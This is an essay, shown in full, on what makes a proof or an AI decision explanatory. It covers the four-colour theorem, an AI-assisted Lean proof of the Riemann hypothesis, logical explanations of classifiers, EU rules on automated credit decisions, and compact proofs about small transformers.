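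Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if an argument like these shows that a smallest map needing five colours can't contain it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had a similar argument for a country with five neighbours, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890. Appel and Haken instead used a list of larger arrangements, 1,482 by Dowek's count. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of them, and the computer checked that each one is reducible.

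Dowek concludes that "all 1,482 arrangements are reducible" is a general statement without a generic proof. He compares the check to drawing 1,482 triangles and finding that in each one the perpendicular bisectors of the sides meet at a single point. We would think that finding needed an explanation, and we wouldn't accept the drawings as one.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Appel and Haken didn't pick their arrangements at random. They looked for ones that were likely to be reducible, and when they couldn't show that one was, they changed the list. So it is no great coincidence that all 1,482 were reducible. It is more surprising that a finite list of this kind exists at all, and the proof shows that it does without giving much idea why.

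In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas shortened the list to 633 arrangements, though their proof also needs a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check every logical step of a version of their proof, which removed any serious doubt that the theorem is true. On Dowek's scale, where a proof with 12 cases explains more than one with 1,482, the proof with 633 should explain somewhat more than the original. But it is hard to see what a reader gains from the shorter list, and Seymour himself was still looking for the "real" reason in 2016. A list of 12 might be different, since someone could work through it by hand and notice what the cases have in common. If so, the vague line between proofs that explain and proofs that don't depends partly on how much a reader can keep in mind.

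### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The *Riemann hypothesis* concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers s and ask where it is zero. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all its zeros have real part ½, so they lie on a single line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error there is at most about 550.

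On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. He released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the archive as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Reading one line every second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Alpöge's note also mentioned a prose version of over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the real one is 60,000.

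The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the day after its release. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the archive is exactly the vetted statement. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of all five of the archive's main theorems, which include a more general version of the hypothesis.

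None of these checks required anyone to know how the proof works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

### Shorter is not always clearer

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, about 76,000 lines long, which he wrote with some colleagues and Claude. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting whatever the final theorems don't use. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this could save at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. So Sernau's group rewrote the proof.

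The original line count greatly exaggerates how much new reasoning there is, so a drop of more than 99% doesn't necessarily mean that there was a simple idea under all that code. Some of the original length was probably waste, since Alpöge warned in the note that the argument might contain many strange and inefficient choices. Jay also reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean and that a human author would have cited in a line or two.

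Sernau's group also released a second edition for people to read, with documentation and a guide to the structure. It has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one. This is a difficulty for Dowek's suggestion that a shorter program gives a deeper explanation, because the group evidently expected readers to learn more from the longer edition.

Length can still be an obstacle. Dowek says that each step of a long calculation, such as a weather forecast, seems to contain a bit of explanation, but we can't put the bits together. The same seems true of long proofs. A specialist could probably follow almost any page of this proof, but needs an outline of what each part is for to put the pages together, and that makes the text longer.

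Such outlines have begun to appear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate limits an error term in a weighted count of the primes up to x. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this error, and if the zero has real part σ, the wave grows roughly like x to the power σ. At x = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, a zero with real part 0.5 gives a wave of about 1,000 and one with real part 0.7 gives about 16,000. The proof shows that certain combinations of these errors never rise much above √x over long ranges, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and similar ranges further out. So no zero can have a real part above 0.5, and because the zeros are symmetrical about the line with real part 0.5, none can have a real part below it either.

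That much is easy to explain, and mathematicians understood it long before 2026. They can't yet explain why the estimate holds. In the four-colour proof, too, the argument that reduces the theorem to a more specific claim is clear enough, and the only obscure part is why that claim holds.

### The general case came too

The more general theorem in the archive makes this a good test of the idea that general laws explain. It concerns *Dirichlet L-functions*, which are sums like the zeta function but with other repeating coefficients. One example is

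1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ...

which helps to count the primes in the sequence 1, 5, 9, 13, and so on. The generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions says that their zeros lie on the same line, again with some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function is the case in which every coefficient is 1.

We can therefore derive the Riemann hypothesis from a more general theorem by specialisation. According to *The architecture of the announced proof*, the hard estimate in the proof of the general theorem is about an arbitrary L-function, so the proof doesn't go through the infinitely many L-functions one at a time. By Dowek's first definition, then, the derivation explains the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard's remark suggests that it doesn't. Dowek can rule out the derivation as an explanation only with the later requirement that an explanation be short and quick to run.

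The general theorem is informative by itself. If only the zeta function had its zeros on the line, we would look for the reason in some peculiarity of that function. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions that has the same kind of symmetry but has some zeros off the line. Unlike the L-functions themselves, it isn't a product with one factor for each prime. Aristotle's test is to remove features until the property disappears, and by that test the property seems to depend on the product over primes rather than the particular coefficients. This narrows down where the reason must lie but doesn't supply it.

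To make the proof readable, Rubinstein went from the general to the particular. The guide on his page, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, covers only the zeta function and works out the simplest case of the construction in full. A reader who understands one case well can often see how the others would go, so the narrower version seems to be the better place to start, at least for learning the proof.

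### Is there an idea in there?

A proof may have no published explanation because it contains no unifying idea, because nobody has yet found the idea it contains, or because someone has found the idea but not written it up. These cases call for different responses. In the first, mathematicians would do better to look for another proof.

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* comes closest to saying that there is no such idea. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching far more moves than any person could. Zador also notes that the proof seems to need no new kind of mathematics. The comparison may be right about how Claude found the proof, but even a blind search can find an elegant proof, and a proof can unify old mathematics without adding any new kind.

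Maier gives better evidence that the proof contains an idea, tracing it to Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, we look for a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution, as (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition. If it is zero m times at each solution, there can be at most D/m solutions, so a larger m gives a better bound.

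It isn't clear what "zero many times over" would mean for ordinary whole numbers. According to Maier, the decisive step, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate the repetition with a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain's length has to grow like the square root of the length of the sum over primes. If this is what makes the proof work, the same idea lies behind the old theorem and the new one.

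Another group, Axiom Math (2026), has already extended the method to further number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b fractions, in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, dated 29 November. Steiner took this kind of variation as the mark of an explanatory proof. The abstract summarises the argument in a sentence: a single quantity built from the theta lifts has an upper and a lower bound whose main parts agree, and what is left over is the estimate about primes. Still, the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts", and AI wrote some of the text. An AI system might adapt a proof successfully without anyone being able to say why the adaptation worked.

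It is harder to tell whether anyone already has the whole idea. Alpöge guided the early part of the search from a simpler problem, so he must have understood a good deal, but he had not mastered large parts of the final argument. Rubinstein's guide is 265 pages long, and the 22 November version still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. If AI systems could easily have turned the proof into a readable explanation, the guide would probably have fewer gaps, though two days is not long. Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding in to hear the lecture.

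Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses offer one way to investigate whether the proof contains an underlying idea. If most of them follow from one or two principles, it does. If each needs its own argument, and every further attempt to shorten the proof stalls, the proof begins to look like a collection of unrelated arguments. A short proof by a completely different route would show that there is a reason the theorem is true, but not that this proof contained it.

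We could test whether a person has the idea by asking about a case where the method must fail. Davenport and Heilbronn's function has zeros off the critical line, so some step of the proof must fail for it. Someone who understands the proof should be able to say which step fails, and why, before trying it in Lean. The proof about prime factorisations passes a similar test, because anyone who follows it can see why it fails for √4.

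These tests would be more reliable than my guess, but the evidence so far suggests that there is a buried idea. The strongest evidence is the extension to other number systems, and the weakest is the shortening.

### A prize for understanding

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) lists the conditions for the prize as a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. Understanding is not among them. Arguably, mathematicians accepted the theorem within days on the strength of the computer checks.

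The Clay Mathematics Institute would apparently not be satisfied if a proof were accepted only because a program had checked it. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2026) refers to the road from the announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute admits that the prize rules date from a time when computer checking was much less developed, but holds that their principles still stand, and that these concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

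De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and put the word "proof" in quotation marks. In their view, a proof is special because we can in principle go through it ourselves and don't have to trust anyone, which requires that we can understand it and share it.

This seems to ask too much of the word "proof". Anyone with a computer can rerun the checks, and dozens of people have. They have to trust the checking programs, but several programs by different authors agree. The sixteen divisions by 37 don't explain their result either, yet nobody would deny that they are a proof. De Toffoli and Duede have a good reason to want more than a computer proof like this one, and that reason is easier to state if we accept that it is a proof.

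Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians have long treated new proofs as a sign of understanding, and that this sign becomes unreliable once machines can produce proofs without understanding. He therefore proposes that universities give credit for "motivated explanations", as they always have for proofs of open problems. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who similarly wants less prestige for being first and more for giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

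### What an unexplained proof is good for

A theorem is useful even to people who don't know why it is true. Maier mentions thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these no longer depend on a conjecture. People have already combined the new proof with existing Lean code to prove *Robin's inequality*, the statement that the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, just over the limit of 19,237. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is under its limit of 39,877.

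The generalized Riemann hypothesis also has practical uses. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, and the proof that it never errs assumed this hypothesis. For a number with a hundred digits, the test needs at most about 106,000 rounds of a simple calculation. The reliability of its answers doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the chain of theta lifts.

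People can also learn from an unexplained proof where an explanation is worth looking for. Until November 2026, anyone who spent years asking why the zeros lie on the line risked finding that some of them don't. The sixteen divisions were useful in the same way, because they showed that Nummela had something to explain.

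## What would a general explanation of an AI decision look like?

Dowek's definition of explanation grew out of a question about decisions. Dowek thinks a bank clerk who refuses someone a loan ought to say why. If the bank leaves the decision to a computer, the computer has to supply the explanation too. A clerk and a customer can rely on a shared sense of what counts as an explanation, but a programmer needs a definition in order to write a program that gives one.

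Suppose the clerk says that the bank rejects all applications without a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. This fits Dowek's definition, because it is a general statement and the refusal is an instance of it. The statement needs no real proof, since the bank made the rule, and Dowek treats such a rule as an axiom. The customer learns the rule and that it is the same for everyone. The customer also learns part of what to change, since an application without a guarantor will be rejected, but one with a guarantor may be rejected too.

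A bank might instead reject everyone with brown eyes. Dowek accepts that this rule would explain a refusal just as well. An explanation doesn't justify a decision, but customers have to know the rule before they can object to it.

We can also ask why a bank has the rule it does, since it could have had a different one. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a program that rejects Nora, a competent job applicant. One explanation compares her with Aron, the successful applicant, who has a very similar CV but stayed longer in earlier jobs. This doesn't tell Nora why staying longer counts. Perhaps the employer finds it costly to replace staff, and so chose to define a good employee as one who stays. Kasirzadeh arranges explanations in levels, from the mathematical structure that represents the problem down to the data about one person.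 Nora might accept the data about her but still object to the employer's definition.

### Cats, dogs and the moon

Nobody wrote the rules that a machine-learning program follows, and it may be hard to find any in it. Dowek describes a program that stores many pictures of cats and dogs and compares each new picture with all of them. If the new picture is closer on average to the dogs, the program classifies it as a dog. The calculation proves that this is the more likely answer, but it includes nothing about the animal's ears, muzzle or any other feature. We can't combine the contributions of the stored pictures into an explanation, just as we can't combine the steps of a weather forecast into one.

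The program classifies as a dog any picture that is closer on average to the stored dogs than to the stored cats. This is a general statement, although Dowek thinks there is none in this case. We can specialise it to the new picture, so the explanation satisfies the first version of Dowek's definition. It fails the later requirement of shortness, because the rule is no use without the whole collection of pictures.

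In another of Dowek's examples, a program has learned to sort landscape photographs by whether the moon is a crescent or full. Someone explains one of its answers by pointing to the small square of the photograph that contains the crescent. According to Dowek, this amounts to a general statement that any picture containing this square most likely shows a crescent moon, whatever else the picture shows.

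That statement is about pictures, but the answer came from a program. To explain the answer, we need a statement about how the program classifies every picture with that square in it. The statement about pictures can be true even if the program doesn't classify them that way. Landscapes are brighter under a full moon, so the program may have learned to go by brightness. If it did, it would answer "full moon" when we pasted the crescent into a bright landscape. The words "whatever the rest of it is like" cover pictures that nobody has taken, so anyone who explains the answer by pointing to the square is claiming to know a law.

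### Enough to settle the decision

Logicians have made "whatever the rest is like" precise. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, give the standard definitions. Suppose the program M gives the answer k for the input v. A set of features X is *sufficient* for this answer if

for all x, if x agrees with v on every feature in X, then M(x) = k.

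An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set from which we can't remove any feature without making it insufficient.

For example, take a bank that approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or if the applicant has a high income and no debt. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible applicants:

| Guarantor | Income | Debt | Possible applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
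| Yes | High or low | Yes or no | 4 | Approve |
| No | High | No | 1 | Approve |
| No | High | Yes | 1 | Refuse |
| No | Low | No | 1 | Refuse |
| No | Low | Yes | 1 | Refuse |

The applicant in the last row has no guarantor, a low income and debt. The lack of a guarantor alone doesn't determine the decision, because the bank approves one kind of applicant without a guarantor. "No guarantor and low income" does determine it, with or without debt, and so does "no guarantor and debt", whatever the income. Each of these pairs covers two of the eight possible applicants. All three features together also determine the decision, but one of them is unnecessary, like the pills in the explanation of why John Jones doesn't become pregnant. The definition automatically removes such conditions.

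The two explanations cover equally many applicants, so generality gives us no reason to prefer either. We could combine them into "no guarantor, and either low income or debt", which covers all three applicants whom the bank refuses, the most that any explanation of a refusal can cover. But "the bank's program refuses you" covers the same three people and is worthless as an explanation, so counting cases isn't enough here either.

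The philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposed in 2022 that an explanation of an AI system's output is a generalisation that shows what the output would have been in other cases. He counts an explanation as deeper if it covers more cases, is more accurate or uses more abstract variables. This is close to Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth, which is easier to apply to programs than to mathematics, because we can run the bank's program on the same applicant with a higher income. From "no guarantor and low income", the applicant can learn that paying off the debt won't help, but not what a higher income would do. They could work out both from the bank's full rule, and neither from "the program refuses you".

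For practical purposes, the applicant may prefer a *contrastive explanation*, which is a set of features, with no unnecessary ones, whose change could reverse the decision. Our applicant has two: the guarantor alone, or income and debt together. These are safer as advice than the abductive explanations. Someone who hears "no guarantor and debt" might pay off the debt and apply again, and the bank would still refuse because of the low income.

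Each abductive explanation shares a feature with each contrastive one, both here and in general. If they had no feature in common, we could keep the features in the abductive explanation fixed while changing those in the contrastive one. The decision would then have to stay the same, yet some change would reverse it, which is a contradiction. Search programs use this connection to find both kinds of explanation together.

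### From one example to a rule

Computer scientists were deriving general rules from explanations of single cases long before the current methods. In 1986, Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described a procedure for this, which they called *explanation-based generalisation*. In one of their examples, the program starts with three general rules: it is safe to put one object on another if the first is lighter, an object's weight is its volume times its density, and an end table normally weighs 5 units. It also has a single case to explain, a box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 that someone has safely put on an end table.

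The program first proves that the box is safe on the end table because its volume times its density, 1 × 0.1, is less than 5. It then goes back through the proof and keeps only what the proof needed, which removes the box's colour, its owner's name, and its particular volume and density. The result is a rule that any object can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. Gandhi and colleagues' program does much the same when it turns a proof about √17 into one about the square root of every prime.

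The procedure works only if someone has already supplied the general knowledge. For a neural network, we have a complete description of how it turns inputs into outputs, because the network is a long formula with known numbers. So we can try to prove why it gave a particular answer and then generalise the proof.

In *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, McMillan (2020) draws on automated reasoning to require that an explanation be a simple proof, so that it doesn't fit one case too closely, and that it have a form we can generalise. McMillan applied these requirements to a network that recognises handwritten digits, but allowed the proof to hold only with high probability. To explain why the network read an image as a 7, the method looks for a short condition on one of the network's inner layers. The image must meet this condition, and the network must nearly always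 answer 7 when the condition is met.

That layer has 4,732 units, and a rule typically needed conditions on about three of them. On average, these rules were right 98.2% of the time, but each held for only 12.3% of the 7s. If the network classifies 1,000 images as 7s, a typical rule covers about 123 of them, along with about two images that the network classifies as something else. When McMillan let the rules cover even fewer images, they became slightly less accurate on new ones. A condition can fit a few examples by luck, so requiring a minimum of generality made such accidental rules less likely.

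### Proofs about whole networks

Other methods guarantee that their explanations hold without exception. In Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, an explanation is a condition that at least one input meets, and the network gives the same answer for every input that meets it. The inputs that meet the condition form the explanation's *impact space*. The method starts with one input's exact values as the condition, so only that input meets it. A solver, a program for logical problems, proves that the network can't give any other answer for that input. The method then extracts from the proof a weaker condition that still guarantees the answer.

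The difficulty is the number of cases. Each neuron inside these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise, which gives two cases per neuron. The deepest networks in the main experiments had 14 layers of 50 neurons, so there are in principle 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations, though most may be impossible.

One version of the method avoids working through separate cases by requiring, as part of the explanation, that the same neurons be active as for the chosen input. For all inputs that meet this condition, the network reduces to a single linear formula, so the solver can treat them alike. This is close to what Dowek means by a generic proof, whereas a solver that has to work through the combinations of active neurons is closer to a brute-force proof.

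Kolárik and colleagues compared explanations with and without the extra condition, using networks that estimate the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. In every comparison, the explanation with all the neurons fixed covered everything that the explanation without fixed neurons covered, although we might expect the condition to make it narrower. The restriction itself doesn't make explanations more general, since the wider explanations are also valid without it. The software didn't find them when the neurons weren't fixed, probably because the solver generalises simple constraints more easily.

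The new versions were also much faster. An earlier method, which translated the whole network directly, never finished for networks with more than four layers, even when allowed 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The new versions handled much deeper networks, although the one that fixes every neuron still ran out of time on some of the image tasks. All these networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

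The explanations can also be very long, taking up megabytes according to Kolárik and colleagues. An image from the set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels and takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation of an answer can be over a thousand times as long as the image. It would then not count as an explanation by Dowek's threshold, which requires an explanation to be shorter than what it explains. People can still learn something from it, because another program can use the formula to draw, in a few seconds, how far the pixels of a digit could darken without changing the network's answer. But the drawing shows only one consequence of the general condition.

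### Three things called generalisation

So far, "general" has meant that an explanation covers many possible inputs. Researchers also call an explanation general if it recurs across a collection of real cases, or if it leads other readers to the same conclusion. An explanation can be general in one of these senses without being general in the others.

Canizales and colleagues study recurrence, explaining image classifiers in terms of concepts such as "forest" instead of pixels. To test a concept, they remove it from the network's internal representation of the image and see whether the answer changes. After they removed all the other concepts, "harbour" was enough to keep the answer "ship" for one picture of a ship, and "forest" was enough to keep the answer "deer" for one picture of a deer.

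A single image can have hundreds of explanations or more, but a few recur across many images. Canizales and colleagues looked at four groups of images, such as all the cars that a network had classified correctly. With the most successful way of removing concepts, five explanations or fewer covered every image in a group. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. When the researchers split each group in half, the most frequent explanations in one half tended to be the most frequent in the other.

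How often an explanation recurs depends on the images in the collection. People often photograph ships in harbours, so "harbour" would recur much less in a collection of ships on the open sea, even if the network were the same. Recurrence also doesn't show that a reason is good. One classifier's most frequent explanations for recognising farmland in satellite images included "fairy" and "coal". If these explanations are accurate, they reveal a fault in the classifier, much as Dowek's brown-eyes rule would reveal a fault in a bank.

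The method's explanations may not be wholly accurate. It gets its words from CLIP, a model that has learned to match images with text. The classifier that produced "fairy" and "coal" was CLIP itself, but for the other classifiers the method has to translate between their internal numbers and CLIP's, and the translation can fail. The guarantee is also weaker than the one Kolárik and colleagues provide, because it rests on an assumption. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, nobody could check that two of them suffice whatever happens to the other 298, since that makes 2²⁹⁸ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume, with some evidence, that putting a concept back never turns the network away from its original answer, so they need to check only the case in which all the other concepts are removed.

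### Does an explanation work on another reader?

In the third sense, an explanation is general if it leads different readers to the same answer. Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning reflects the problem and not a quirk of the model that wrote it, other models that read it should reach the same answer. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested this with five models of very different sizes.

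They replaced one model's reasoning with reasoning written by another, then measured how often the models agreed with one another. Since a model could copy an answer from the text, they first had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer. In one set of 100 questions, the models had to calculate a clinical value from notes about a patient. Sharing the reasoning raised agreement from a baseline of 25% to 66%. Another set, unlike the first, required the models to find a general rule: they saw five pairs of inputs and outputs and had to state the instruction that connects them. Agreement there rose only from 54% to 62%, though on a looser measure.

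The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. On the medical questions, a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45% without written reasoning to 24% with reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 44%, from 18% without reasoning.

Further training showed that agreement and accuracy can come apart. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the medical questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and again gave their reasoning to the five others:

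| Model that wrote the reasoning | Agreement among readers, before and after training | Readers' accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 11%, 39% | 30%, 29% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 25%, 46% | 25%, 44% |

After the DeepSeek model was trained, the readers of its reasoning agreed on an answer far more often, but they didn't choose the right answer any more often.

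People also seem to prefer reasoning that leads models to agree. When fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare rated reasoning from four sources, the sources that produced more agreement among models tended to get better ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. This is weak evidence because there were only four sources, and the participants judged how clear the reasoning was without having to use it.

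Probably none of this measures explanation. Dowek's example of a proof that explains nothing, the long multiplication of 7678 by 3706, would do extremely well on this test because it leads every careful reader to 28454668. The test measures how reliably a text leads readers to its conclusion. An explanation should do that, but so does any proof its readers can follow. A better test might give the second model a related question rather than the same one. Reading why 12345679 × 36 is a row of 4s also lets someone work out 12345679 × 63, whereas after reading only the multiplication they would have to start again.

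### True of the program, but not its reason

Pal and colleagues distinguish their question from whether the written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A text could lead all five models to the same answer and still misdescribe how the first one reached it. Similarly, a rule about a program's behaviour can be provably true without describing how the program produces that behaviour.

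Suppose the bank's program runs its tests in order. If there is a guarantor, it approves the loan and stops. Otherwise it checks for debt, and if there is any, it refuses the loan and stops. It checks income only if there is no debt. Our applicant has no guarantor, a low income and a debt, so the program stops at the debt. "No guarantor and low income" is still an abductive explanation of the refusal. It is true of the program, covers other applicants and contains nothing superfluous, but it cites an income that the program never read.

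Now suppose another bank's program looks up each decision in a list of the eight possible applicants. It makes the same decisions as the first bank's program, so the two have the same abductive and contrastive explanations, which are defined only by inputs and outputs. But the second program doesn't apply a general condition. The two programs differ much as the algebra about equal steps differs from the table of sixteen divisions.

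How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. It doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know what to change, or whether someone else in the same position would get the same answer, because they can answer both questions using a rule that holds for all possible inputs, whichever program the bank uses. It matters more to a programmer who has to change the system. If the first bank deleted its test for debt, it would still refuse our applicant, but because of income, which played no part in the decision before the change.

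Knowing how the program reaches its decisions is also one way to find out in advance whether a rule will hold for new cases when nobody has checked all the possible inputs, which is normal for large systems. A rule that fits every applicant so far may be like the rule about cubes of gold. Perhaps everyone without a guarantor who has applied so far also had a debt. "The bank refuses everyone without a guarantor" would then fit the records but fail for the first such applicant with a high income and no debt.

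### What European law requires

In the European Union, these distinctions have legal consequences. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires. When the customer sought to have that decision enforced, the enforcement court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice.

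The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the main requirement: the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The word "actually" seems to exclude a rule that merely matches the program's decisions. If so, the first bank couldn't satisfy the court by citing an income that its program never read, even though the rule about income is true. The word "principles" suggests something general, although the court doesn't ask for the widest rule available.

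The court adds that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far different data about them would have changed the result. Buijsman would count this contrastive information as part of an explanation. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it wouldn't be concise and intelligible. Dowek reaches the same conclusion from the weather forecast, and compares the duty to explain a decision clearly to a court's duty to provide an interpreter. A company also can't refuse simply because its method is a trade secret. It has to show the information to the authority or court in charge, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

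Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if the decision relied on certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty to provide it falls on the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, as Agentliability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The bank loan is a typical case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

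It isn't clear when people can start to use this right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both Article 86 and the main rules on high-risk systems, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of those rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that whatever the new law did not postpone has applied since 2 August 2026, so Article 86 is probably already in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a credit-scoring program high-risk doesn't apply yet. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under the AI Act until December 2027. Until then, a customer whose application a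 program has rejected has a stronger case under the GDPR and the judgment of 2025.

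## Can a neural network's behaviour be explained by a short proof?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal parts. Their descriptions are usually informal and hard to evaluate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using such a description to prove how often a network is right. If the description is good, the proof should be much shorter than one that checks every input.

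Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each trained from a different random starting point. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average, the networks gave the right answer for about 99.92% of inputs.

A transformer uses *attention*, giving each number a weight and working with the weighted mixture. In these networks, the weight depends almost entirely on the number's size and grows about 3.4 times with each increase of 1. If the input is 5, 12, 40, 41, then 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest. Another part of the network copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network finds the largest number by giving it the most weight.

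### What a shorter proof gives up

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. A shorter proof relies on the fact that the network works with a mixture of the numbers in its input. In the input 3, 17, 50, 20, for example, the largest number is 50 and the last, where the network computes its answer, is 20. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must give the right answer for this input if it does so for some simpler ones, which contain 50, 20 and at most one of the other two numbers. Examples are 3, 3, 50, 20 and 17, 17, 50, 20. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power.

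Their sub-cubic proofs avoid even the combinations of three. In these proofs, they treat all the numbers well below the largest alike, study the parts of the network separately, and assume the worst case wherever they skip a calculation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
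| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers we would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, given what the proof assumes about the network's structure. The brute-force proof assumes nothing, so we need a score for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million inputs.

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The next step shortens the proof by only another factor of sixteen and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Understanding can also improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof. For example, one shortcut uses the fact that some of the network's internal tables hardly vary in one direction. Without it, the sub-cubic proof is about as long but guarantees only 34.9%.

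All these proofs contain a cut, in Dowek's sense. Gross and colleagues first prove that, for every network of this design, a certain calculation gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Then they apply this result to one network by running the calculation. But the brute-force proof has the same form, so the cut can't be what makes the cubic proof more explanatory. The two proofs differ in how many cases the calculation goes through.

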